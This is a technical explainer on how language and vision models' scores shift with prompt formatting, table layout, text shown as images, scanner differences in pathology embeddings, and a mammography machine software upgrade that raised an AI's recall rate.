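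A single space can change a model's score on a multiple-choice test. In a common format, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the software compares the probabilities of the option letters, either alone ("B") or with the space attached ("·B"). *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that attaching the space raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut its calibration error from 2.58 to 0.50. The choice made no difference with numbered options, because this model's tokenizer always splits the space from the digit.

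### FormatSpread

The best-known measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their program, FormatSpread, treats a prompt format as a set of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. It varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style, but not the wording. Its rules also exclude formats that nobody would write.

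The spread is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the program tries formats on small batches and gives more questions to those that seem likely to be best or worst.

Sclar and colleagues tested prompt formats on 53 classification tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In a search over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

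In one task, LLaMA-2-7B sorted passages into four types of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so with the colons the model must have chosen wrong labels systematically. It evidently had the knowledge to do the task, since it did well with the other format.

A simple classifier could identify which of ten formats a prompt used with at least 98% accuracy from a compressed version of LLaMA-2-7B's embedding of the prompt. A model can encode the format and still answer correctly, but tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads.

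### How much of the spread came from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt, with different instructions and answer formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when software compared the probabilities of the options. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answer and a second model judged whether it was right, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give the range under the judge as 0.17, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

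However, this comparison also changes whether the model writes out its answer, which may give it room to reason, so the improvement may not be due to scoring alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models wrote out their answers under both scoring methods, which helps isolate the effect of scoring. Software that recognises equivalent formulas ranked the models about as consistently across prompts as the judge did.

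Human annotators then checked 50 questions per test under all 12 prompts. Gemma-2 was either always right or always wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its average accuracy can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change between right and wrong, as with clicks on restyled web pages. A plausible reason is that Gemma-2 was often close to guessing on GPQA, so a small change in the prompt could change its answer.

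Strict output rules can still cause large losses. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions to four models with five sets of formatting instructions. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst sets was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. When the instructions asked for JSON (a structured data format) with no other markup, Phi-4 put a code marker before its output 85% of the time. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%.

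A company whose software expected plain JSON would have the same trouble, but the result doesn't show that Phi-4 couldn't answer the questions. Mehta also cut off every output at 24 tokens, although one set of instructions asked for reasoning before the answer. Asking for a different output changes the task, so it isn't a pure input shift.

More recent models vary less when only the input format changes. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) had models write database queries from information in four formats. Average accuracy was 75.4% for YAML, 74.9% for Markdown, and 72.3% for both JSON and TOON, a more compact format. The gap between a model's best and worst format was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 12.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.2 for Llama 4 Scout.

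The smaller gaps may be noise. *Notation Matters* (2026) reports 9,649 trials over 11 models, or about 219 per model in each format. If all four formats were equally good and each answer were an independent draw, a model with 85% accuracy would still show an average gap of about 5 points between its best and worst formats.

So the spread seems to have shrunk for strong models on questions with clear answers, when the scoring accepts any correct wording. None of these studies repeats FormatSpread's 53 tasks on newer models, so it is hard to say by how much. Smaller models can still be sensitive to format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between solved examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

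### One table in four arrangements

Tables are a harder case, because a table has two dimensions and a prompt has only one. Here is a small table as CSV (values separated by commas), as JSON, as Markdown, and as CSV with rows and columns swapped:

```
Name,Age,City
Ana,34,Lima
Ben,51,Oslo

[{"Name":"Ana","Age":34,"City":"Lima"},
 {"Name":"Ben","Age":51,"City":"Oslo"}]

| Name | Age | City |
|------|-----|------|
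| Ana  | 34  | Lima |
| Ben  | 51  | Oslo |

Name,Ana,Ben
Age,34,51
City,Lima,Oslo
```

To find Ben's age in the first version, a model must match "Age", the second label, to the second value in Ben's row. In JSON, the label is next to the value.

Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, tested such lookups on a GPT-3 model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

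| Format | Value at a given row and column | Column that holds a value | Row that holds a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 65.6 | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| JSON | 71.4 | 65.0 | 78.9 |
| Markdown | 48.7 | 61.4 | 73.3 |
| JSON, rows and columns swapped | 92.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Swapping rows and columns also changes the right answer, so the zero does not come from an input shift as defined here. In the small table above, the column that holds 51 is "Age" before the swap and "Ben" after it. The model often kept giving the old label, which is still an error.

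A question about a table, such as "How old is Ben?", has the same answer however the table is laid out. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on tasks of this kind, using seven table formats and four rearrangements of the table. No format was consistently best. Changing the format moved a model's score on a set of questions by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rearranging the table moved its overall score by about 0.03. But for a single question, the best and worst of the 35 versions differed by 0.30 on average even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose scores varied least.

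Newer models also differ in which format suits them. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests agents on questions about a large collection of documents, seven of 11 agents did better with tables in HTML than in Markdown, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Markdown. Most of the differences were small.

Gaps can be much larger on direct lookups. In *TABVERSE* (2026), Qwen3-30B scored 44.7% on cell lookup with HTML tables and 28.9% with Markdown. Some gaps of this kind can arise because the format loses information. Kim, Kang and Jung point out in *LTEM* (2026) that CSV and ordinary Markdown have no way to mark merged cells.

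### Why distant cells are harder to connect

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, wrote out the same 256-cell tables in two ways. One listed the column labels once and then gave the rows. The other gave the columns one after another, each with its label in front. The model received a value in one column and had to return the value from another column in the same row. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were:

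| Table shape | Row by row (% correct) | Column by column (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 rows, 4 columns | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 rows, 64 columns | 2.7 | 42.0 |

If the answer in the wide table is in row 3, column 40, writing the table row by row puts that value 192 entries after its label, and the model must match the 40th label to the 40th value in the row. When the table is written column by column, the value is only three entries after its label. The known value in column 10 is then 150 entries from the answer, but the model only has to match the third of four values in one column to the third of four in another.

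The errors fit this account. On wide tables written row by row, the model picked a value from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4% of the time. On tall tables written column by column, it usually picked a value from the right column but the wrong row.

Distance could still be a side effect of something else, so Ma and colleagues also tried a task without a table. They listed labelled values from four groups and asked which value two of the groups shared. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's values were listed together and 11% when the groups were fully mixed. Both lists contained the same tokens, so the drop can't be due to a longer input diluting attention. Both experiments used only small models that had to answer without reasoning, and larger models may well cope better.

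Repeating the labels, as JSON does, puts each label close to its value but makes the rows longer. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that this helped with lookups and hurt calculations across several rows. The best format therefore depends on which cells the model must connect to answer the question.

### Typed text and pictured text

A larger change is to give the model a picture of the same text, so that it has to read the words from image patches. These pictures are usually clean, unlike the scanned pages discussed earlier, so a wrong answer could come from misread characters or from weaker reasoning after the model has read the text correctly.

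*Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) separated the two by testing each maths problem as typed text, as a picture, and as the model's own transcription of the picture. If misreading caused the errors, the model should do as badly on the transcription as on the picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The first two rows below come from *Seeing Isn't Enough* and the last two from *Reading, Not Thinking*.

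| Model and test | Typed (%) | Picture (%) | Own transcription (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MATH-500 | 50.9 | 39.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 | 75.5 | 70.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.2, GSM8K | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |

In the first three rows, transcription brought accuracy fully back to the level for typed text, so the picture contained what the model needed and the model could read it. GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy with the picture but did much worse with its transcription, so the transcription check can evidently introduce errors.

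Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model correctly transcribed 97% of all the problems and would have got many of them wrong in typed form too. Misreading is rare, but it does lower accuracy. The model failed on 11 of the 16 problems it transcribed incorrectly, compared with 27% of those it transcribed correctly.

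On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters in reply to a typed problem and 32 when the problem was shown as a picture. With pictures, it mostly skipped the working and just gave an answer. This may be because training on images rewards short answers.

The gap is smaller in newer models but remains. Lau and colleagues found that when GPQA questions were given as images instead of text, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 77.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and from 73.9% to 65.6% for Qwen3.6-27B. On the easier MATH-500, the two models lost only 2 to 3 points. These tests had no transcription step, so some of the loss could come from the models misreading symbols.

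In *TokenSwap* (2026), adding blank white images to typed questions changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so input length does not explain the drop in accuracy when questions are shown as images. The look of the text matters more. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 38 points. A handwriting font did the most harm, although the two models they checked misread at most about 6% of the words in it.

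Pictures can also help when position matters. *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (2026) trained models to swap the rows and columns of a grid of numbers. On 20 by 20 grids, accuracy was 0.8% with typed numbers and 90.8% with a picture, probably because a picture keeps vertical neighbours close. Pictures don't always work better for tables, though. In *TeleTables* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2% on questions about telecom tables with pictures and 85.6% with HTML.

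### Reporting a range

Testing in a single format can put the wrong model first. If model A scores 82%, 80% and 78% in three formats and model B scores 84%, 72% and 66%, B wins in the first format, although A is better on average and in the worst case. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. They recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats. Mehta would also report the mean and the share of answers that the scoring software could read.

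Testing more formats can only widen the gap between the best and worst scores, and noise widens it too. If ten formats are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and each gets its own 250 questions, the best and worst scores will differ by about 9 points on average. Using the same questions for every format removes much of this noise, and repeating one format shows how much remains. A report should therefore give the number of formats and questions along with the lowest, average and highest scores. The share of questions with the same result in every format is also useful, because it shows how often answers switch between right and wrong, even when those changes cancel out in the average.

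A company that always sends its model the same kind of prompt has less use for the full range. Sclar and colleagues say it can reasonably choose one format that works well. It should then test that format with the software that will read the answers, and test again when it changes the format or the model.

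## Recording devices: why a rescanned object can look new to a model

A new scanner can change nearly every pixel value in an image while leaving its content, framing and resolution the same. The clearest evidence of how this affects models comes from pathology, where a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several scanners. Some models give two scans of a slide embeddings so far apart that the second scan looks like a new object, although the models can usually still recognise the slide.

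### What a scanner adds to an image

Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. A scanner photographs the slide through a microscope lens, and its software turns the sensor's readings into a compressed image file. Thiringer and colleagues list colour response, resolution, compression and later image processing among the differences between scanners.

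Suppose a row of six pixels crosses the edge of a nucleus, and a perfect lens would record 200, 200, 200, 100, 100, 100. A lens that spreads each point of light evenly over three pixels gives 200, 200, 167, 133, 100, 100. The software may then sharpen the image. One common method subtracts the average of each pixel and its neighbours from the pixel's value, then adds the difference to the pixel. The row becomes 200, 211, 167, 133, 89, 100. The edge looks crisper, but it now has a light rim on one side and a dark rim on the other, as will every nucleus that goes through this scanner.

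Devices also differ in how they process colour. A sensor's red, green and blue filters overlap in the light they let through, so the software calculates each final colour value from a mixture of readings. If one manufacturer's formula for red is 1.2 times the red reading minus 0.2 times the green, a pink spot with readings of 220 and 150 gets a final red value of 234. If another manufacturer's formula uses weights of 1.1 and 0.1, the same readings give 227.

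Compression adds rounding errors. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of fixed patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A strength of 37 becomes 40 if the software rounds to multiples of 10, and 32 if it rounds to multiples of 16. Coarse rounding can leave faint edges every eight pixels across the slide.

Only some of these differences are visible. In Thiringer and colleagues' collection, images from a Grundium scanner and a Philips scanner differ clearly in colour, while those from two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model look identical. Blur also varied, and for some slides a routine step that discards blurry parts would have removed very different amounts depending on the scanner, so the team left that step out.

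Laboratories also affect how a slide looks, because they cut tissue to different thicknesses and use different batches of stain. These differences are in the slide itself, so rescanning doesn't change them. A comparison between hospitals mixes the effects of the laboratory with those of the scanner.

A device signature can be too faint to detect in a small piece of an image but clear in the whole image. Pathology models process a slide as many tiles, small squares a few hundred pixels wide, and a simple way to represent the slide is to average their embeddings. Suppose a scanner adds 0.2 to one number in every embedding, and differences in tissue make that number vary by about 1 from tile to tile. That variation hides the shift in a single tile. If the tiles vary independently, the average over 1,000 of them varies by only about 0.03, so a shift of 0.2 stands out. Neighbouring tiles resemble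 each other, so averaging reduces the variation less in practice. Thiringer and colleagues still found this pattern in Virchow, a large pathology model. Its tile embeddings separated the two Hamamatsu scanners slightly, and the averaged embeddings separated them more clearly.

### Why training leaves the signature in place

Most pathology foundation models learn from unlabelled slides, a method called self-supervised training. The software takes a tile from an image file and makes two altered copies, for example by cropping it in two ways and changing the colours. It then adjusts the model to make the embeddings of the two copies more alike. The model learns to ignore whatever differs between such copies, such as the position of the crop.

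Both copies come from the same file, so they went through the same lens, sharpening and compression. If the training collection includes a second scan of the slide, the software normally treats it as a separate image. Nothing in the training indicates that the two scans show the same tissue, so it doesn't specifically teach the model to place them together.

The signature can help a model with the training task. In contrastive learning, one version of the method, the model has to pick out a copy's partner from a group of other images. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, divided equally among five scanners. Guessing at random gives an average penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.91. A model that can tell only which scanner an image came from narrows the choice to 200 candidates, which lowers the penalty to ln 200, or 5.30.

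Most recent pathology models use DINOv2 or a close relative, which doesn't involve picking a match from a set of candidates. But training still has to prevent all images from getting the same embedding, and scanner traces are an easy way to keep them apart. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) give a similar explanation in general terms in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. Self-supervised training rewards a model for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, and technical traces recur along with the biology.

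Random colour changes should weaken the colour part of the signature, because the two copies then differ in colour. They evidently don't remove all of it, since Thiringer and colleagues found that most models encoded the scanner despite extensive alterations to the training images.

### The hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis

A signature is even more useful to a model when it correlates with the right answer. The pneumonia study mentioned earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), is a well-known example, though its convolutional network is now an old design. The study used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained to identify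 the source was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

A rule can score well at detecting pneumonia using only the hospital, by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images in the two collections come from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the images without pneumonia. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH 73.1% of the time, and the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25.2% of cases, both come from the same hospital, a tie that counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.126, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

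A model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a test that mixed their images. Within either hospital, where knowing the source is no help, it did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone:

| Test images | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on NIH | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

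The models did worse elsewhere in three of five comparisons, but only two of those drops show that the models transferred badly. These are the drops between Mount Sinai and the NIH, one in each direction. The third is the fall from 0.931 on the mixed test to 0.815 in Indiana. Because 0.815 is higher than the same model's score within either of its own hospitals, most of that fall came from losing the shortcut. The two comparisons without a significant drop both used Indiana's images, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so they could easily have missed a drop.

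Zech and colleagues also tested the shortcut directly by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the model scored higher on new images from those hospitals but no higher in Indiana.

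The model probably relied only partly on the X-ray machine to identify the hospital. The team's heat maps highlighted the markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, among other regions. Most of the Mount Sinai images also came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. And each collection got its pneumonia labels by a different method, so some of the drop in performance between hospitals may reflect disagreement about what counts as pneumonia.

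### One slide on five scanners

Paired rescans avoid these complications. Thiringer and colleagues ran their 384 slides, each scanned five times, through 13 pathology models and a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs. They averaged the tile embeddings of each scan and measured the cosine distance between scans of the same slide. The distances varied a lot between scanner pairs. For most of the image-only models, scans from different scanners formed separate clusters.

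They also measured how often a model could match a slide to its own rescan. For each slide on one scanner, they looked for the nearest embedding among all 384 scans from another. Picking at random would find the right slide once in 384 attempts. Between the lower-magnification Grundium scanner and the Philips scanner, the model CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides. Phikon-v2, which had the lowest average of all the models, matched 25.8%. That is a poor result for a model that hospitals might use to search for similar cases, but it is about 100 times better than chance, so even the weakest model kept a good deal of information that identifies the slide.

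Every model matched nearly all the slides between the two Hamamatsu scanners. Rescanning in itself therefore does little harm, and the embeddings contain enough detail to tell 384 breast tumours apart. The failures come from differences between scanner models.

A short distance between two scans of the same slide can be misleading if the model places all slides close together. The ResNet did this, so it had the shortest distances of any model but was near the bottom at matching slides. Suppose one model puts two scans of a slide 0.01 apart and different patients 0.02 apart, while another puts them 0.10 and 0.50 apart. The scans are closer together in the first model, but the distance between them is half the distance between patients, compared with a fifth in the second.

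CONCHv1.5 and its predecessor CONCH were among the best on every measure of the embeddings. Both learned from captioned images as well as from slides. CONCHv1.5 started from the weights of UNI, which had some of the longest distances between scans, so the later training probably made much of the difference. A caption is likely to describe the tissue and leave out the scanner, so images of the same kind of tumour from different devices will tend to have similar captions. This gives the model a link between them that self-supervised training lacks. Thiringer and colleagues instead credit the variety of the images, since CONCH learned from over a million image-caption pairs taken from medical papers. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

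Larger and newer models were not reliably more stable. UNI2-h was not consistently better than the smaller UNI, and Virchow2 was no more stable than Virchow despite training on about twice as many slides.

### Tissue type against hospital

A model that can't match a slide to its rescan may still place tumours near tumours and healthy tissue near healthy tissue, which is enough for many purposes. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that measures this kind of grouping. It covers 28 types of tissue and tumour from 34 medical centres, and the team used it to test 20 models. The final version of the paper appeared in Nature Communications in June 2026.

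According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part, simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier used the same shortcut as in the pneumonia study. It had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal.

PathoROB's main measure is the robustness index, which looks at the tiles nearest to a given tile in the embedding. Suppose the tile shows a tumour and comes from hospital A, and these are its ten nearest neighbours:

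| Neighbour's tissue | Neighbour's hospital | Number | Role in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A | 4 | ignored |
| Tumour | another | 3 | evidence for tissue |
| Normal | A | 2 | evidence for hospital |
| Normal | another | 1 | ignored |

The index is the number of neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital, divided by that number plus the number with different tissue from the same hospital. Here it is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The other neighbours are left out because they match the tile in both respects or in neither, so they can't show whether tissue or hospital matters more. PathoROB adds up both counts over all tiles before dividing. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours share the tile's tissue type, 0 means that they all share its hospital, and 0.5 means that the two counts are equal.

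The calculation leaves out tiles from the same slide because they are often near neighbours. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) examined nine prostate slides from one hospital and found that 55% to 64% of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide, compared with 11% by chance. Some of this closeness may be due to how the laboratory prepared the slide, but tiles from one patient also share real biology.

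Before PathoROB, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) proposed a different formula in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They divide the number of neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type by the number from the same hospital, so the break-even point is 1. In the example, seven neighbours show tumour and six come from hospital A, which gives a ratio of 7/6, or 1.17. If one of the three tumour neighbours from other hospitals had instead matched in neither respect, the ratio would be 6/6, or 1, and PathoROB's index would be 2/4, or 0.5. The two scales always put a given set of neighbours on the same side of break-even.

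They differ on how far it is from break-even. Neighbours that match in both respects count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Without the four such neighbours in the example, the ratio would be 3/2. In de Jong and colleagues' collection of 2,000 tiles, it could range from about 1/4 to 4.

With the 50 nearest neighbours, only one of ten models, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. They also examined cases where a nearest-neighbour classifier confused breast and colon cancer. The tiles for each cancer came from five hospitals, so if the hospital made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital over 95% of the time.

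Scores on PathoROB depend heavily on the collection used. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report robustness indices for unmodified models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The Camelyon tiles show lymph nodes with and without spread of breast cancer, the TCGA tiles come from a large American cancer archive, and the Tolkach tiles come from the oesophagus.

| Model | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach | Average |
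|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.703 | 0.812 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon is only 0.019, but the model does separate tumour from normal tissue, mostly within each hospital. Grisi and colleagues found that a classifier that took a vote among a tile's nearest neighbours in Phikon-v2's embedding could tell tumour from normal with 95.4% accuracy. For 83% of the tiles, the 11 nearest neighbours included none of the kind that the index counts, because they were nearly all the same tissue from the same hospital. The index is therefore based on the remaining 17%. A laboratory that classified slides from a new hospital this way would have no neighbours from that hospital to compare them with.

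Grisi and colleagues propose a different measure that includes every tile. For each tile, they calculate d₁, the average distance to the five nearest tiles from the same hospital with different tissue, and d₂, the average distance to the five nearest tiles from other hospitals with the same tissue. The score is (d₁ − d₂)/(d₁ + d₂), which is positive when tissue matters more than hospital. If d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.2, the score is 0.2.

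On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median, and Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest, 0.20. On TCGA, 19 were positive, and on Tolkach all 20 were. These results suggest that, at least for broad tissue types, it is now too sweeping to say that pathology models encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than the biology, which is how *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises earlier studies. However, a model with a positive median can still fail on some tiles. Even Virchow2 scored zero or below on 12.9% of the Camelyon tiles, and Hibou-L, the worst model, did so on 99.3%. Some newer models do better. *croma*, the software that accompanies the measure, lists a median of 0.32 on Camelyon for RudolfV-2-S.

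A comparison by Grisi and colleagues fits the training explanation well. They included a DINOv2 model trained on ordinary photographs rather than slides, and its median on Camelyon, 0.05, was higher than those of 11 pathology models. Training on slides had made most pathology models better at recognising tumours, but it had apparently also taught many of them to tell one hospital's slides from another's.

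Virchow2 did well on PathoROB but badly in Thiringer and colleagues' tests, where its neighbourhoods were among the least stable. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model scores well on PathoROB if it keeps tumours near tumours, even if each tumour has different neighbours on every scanner. Thiringer and colleagues checked whether the same patients stayed neighbours, and all of their patients had breast cancer. Breast tumours differ less from each other than from normal tissue, so a shift of the same size disturbs their neighbourhoods more.

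The test results also differ on the effect of scale. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 in PathoROB between the size of a model's training set and its robustness, while Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship. A correlation of 0.69 allows many exceptions, and larger training sets usually include more hospitals as well as more scanners.

### How the embeddings move

PathoROB compares hospitals, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from scanners. Filiot and colleagues found a clue in the Camelyon slides, which come from five Dutch medical centres. Three of the centres used the same model of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. In Phikon-v2's embeddings, tiles from the first three centres formed a single cluster, and tiles from each of the other two formed their own.

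The team then clustered the tiles without using any labels and compared the clusters with the centres and with the diagnosis. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The index was 0.46 for the centre and 0.00 for whether the tile showed metastasis, meaning cancer that had spread to the lymph node.

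If the five centres supplied equal numbers of tiles, grouping the tiles purely by scanner would score about 0.48 against the centres, because it would merge three of them. The clusters' score of 0.46 is almost the same, so they may follow the scanner very closely. This is not conclusive, since the two centres with other scanners also had their own laboratories.

To isolate the scanner's effect, Filiot and colleagues used a collection in which seven scanners had recorded the same slides. They plotted the H-Optimus-0 embeddings of 225 colorectal cancer tiles, all with the same stain, in two dimensions for each scanner. The clouds of points kept much the same shape and appeared mostly to have shifted as a whole, so changing the scanner had added roughly the same offset to every embedding.

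Suppose slides 1, 2 and 3 come from different patients and have embeddings (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) on an old scanner. A new scanner adds such an offset, giving (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5). Each slide is 5 units from its own rescan but only 1 or 2 from the other patients' slides on the same scanner. If we search only the new scans, each old scan still matches its own rescan. If we search all the scans together, the other patients' slides rank above it. If the offset were (1.2, 0) instead, the new scan of slide 1 would be at (2.2, 0), and the old scan of slide 2 would match it instead of its own rescan. In each case, subtracting the offset from the new embeddings restores every match.

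Thiringer and colleagues found that the typical distance between patients changed with the scanner for most of the models that use only images. A simple offset could produce this change even though it would leave the clouds the same shape, because they used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between points as seen from the origin. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding 1 to every number moves them to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which reduces their cosine distance to 0.2 but leaves the straight-line distance between them unchanged.

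Still, the offset probably doesn't account for the whole shift. The plot reduces the 1,536 numbers in each embedding to two, so it could easily hide changes of shape, and it covers only one model and one stain. Filiot and colleagues think correcting the embeddings afterwards can remove only part of the shift.

They also tested H-Optimus-0 on a harder version of the matching task. They took 480 tissue samples, each recorded by five scanners, and cut every image into 16 tiles. Given a tile from one scanner, the model had to find the four images of the same tile from the other scanners. The candidates included the other tiles from the same sample and tiles from all the other slides. Adjacent tiles can look almost identical, so a model that is sensitive to the scanner can easily rank a neighbouring tile, or a tile from the same scanner, above the true match.

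H-Optimus-0 scored 0.91 in mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. To calculate it, one goes down the ranked list, at each true match takes the share of results so far that are correct, and then averages those shares. If the four matches are in places 1, 2, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, which average 0.92. A model that always ranked the matches this way would therefore score about the same as H-Optimus-0. Extra training raised the score to 0.99, but even the original model clearly recognised most of the tiles.

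Rescanning a tile shifts its representation in H-Optimus-0, but not so far that it looks like a new object. H-Optimus-0 is one of the more robust models, and Phikon-v2 would probably do worse. How much the shift matters also depends on what the model is used for. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several, including Virchow, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Virchow was one of the least stable models in Thiringer and colleagues' study, but both results can be true because a classifier can tolerate large shifts in directions it doesn't use.

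The simplest classifiers multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. If every embedding shifts by the same offset in a direction that such a classifier uses, every total changes by the same amount. This can change decisions without changing the ranking, as in the earlier example of ten X-rays. Thiringer and colleagues used more complicated classifiers, so the scores may not all have moved by the same amount.

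## Medical imaging in use: stable rankings, failing thresholds

In the earlier example of ten X-rays, a new machine raised every score, which doubled the recall rate but left the ranking unchanged. Something similar has happened in breast screening with several commercial systems.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each set of mammograms (breast X-rays) a score from 0 to 1. Its AUC was 0.95, but at its maker's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women. The screening service's human readers had recalled 5.0%.

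That is 477 recalls per 1,000 women instead of 50, in a group where the service found about eight cancers per 1,000. This can happen even when the AUC is high. Most women with cancer scored higher than most women without it, but the preset threshold was so low for these images that 47% of the women without cancer scored above it.

The machines are a likely reason. All five were Hologic Selenia Dimensions units, and Mia's maker, Kheiron, had not evaluated the program on that model. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic and three other manufacturers, but had calibrated it on an older Hologic model.

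Kheiron then used about 16,000 examinations from the site to set a local threshold of 0.2938. This work also revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. Mia had not changed, but the image headers, the technical records stored with each image, showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

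Mia's monthly recall rate was between 83 and 132 women per 1,000 before the upgrade and between 238 and 386 after it. The first human reader's monthly rate was between 38 and 69 before and between 25 and 79 after. That reader caught 85% of the cancers before the upgrade and 88% after. The new images were therefore no harder for people to read.

This comparison is nearly as good as a paired rescan. The same machines imaged different women before and after the upgrade, but the women came from the same area. To explain the result, a change in the population would also have had to occur at each machine on the day of its upgrade. However, the upgrade can't explain most of the 477 recalls at the preset threshold, because more than 80% of the examinations took place before it.

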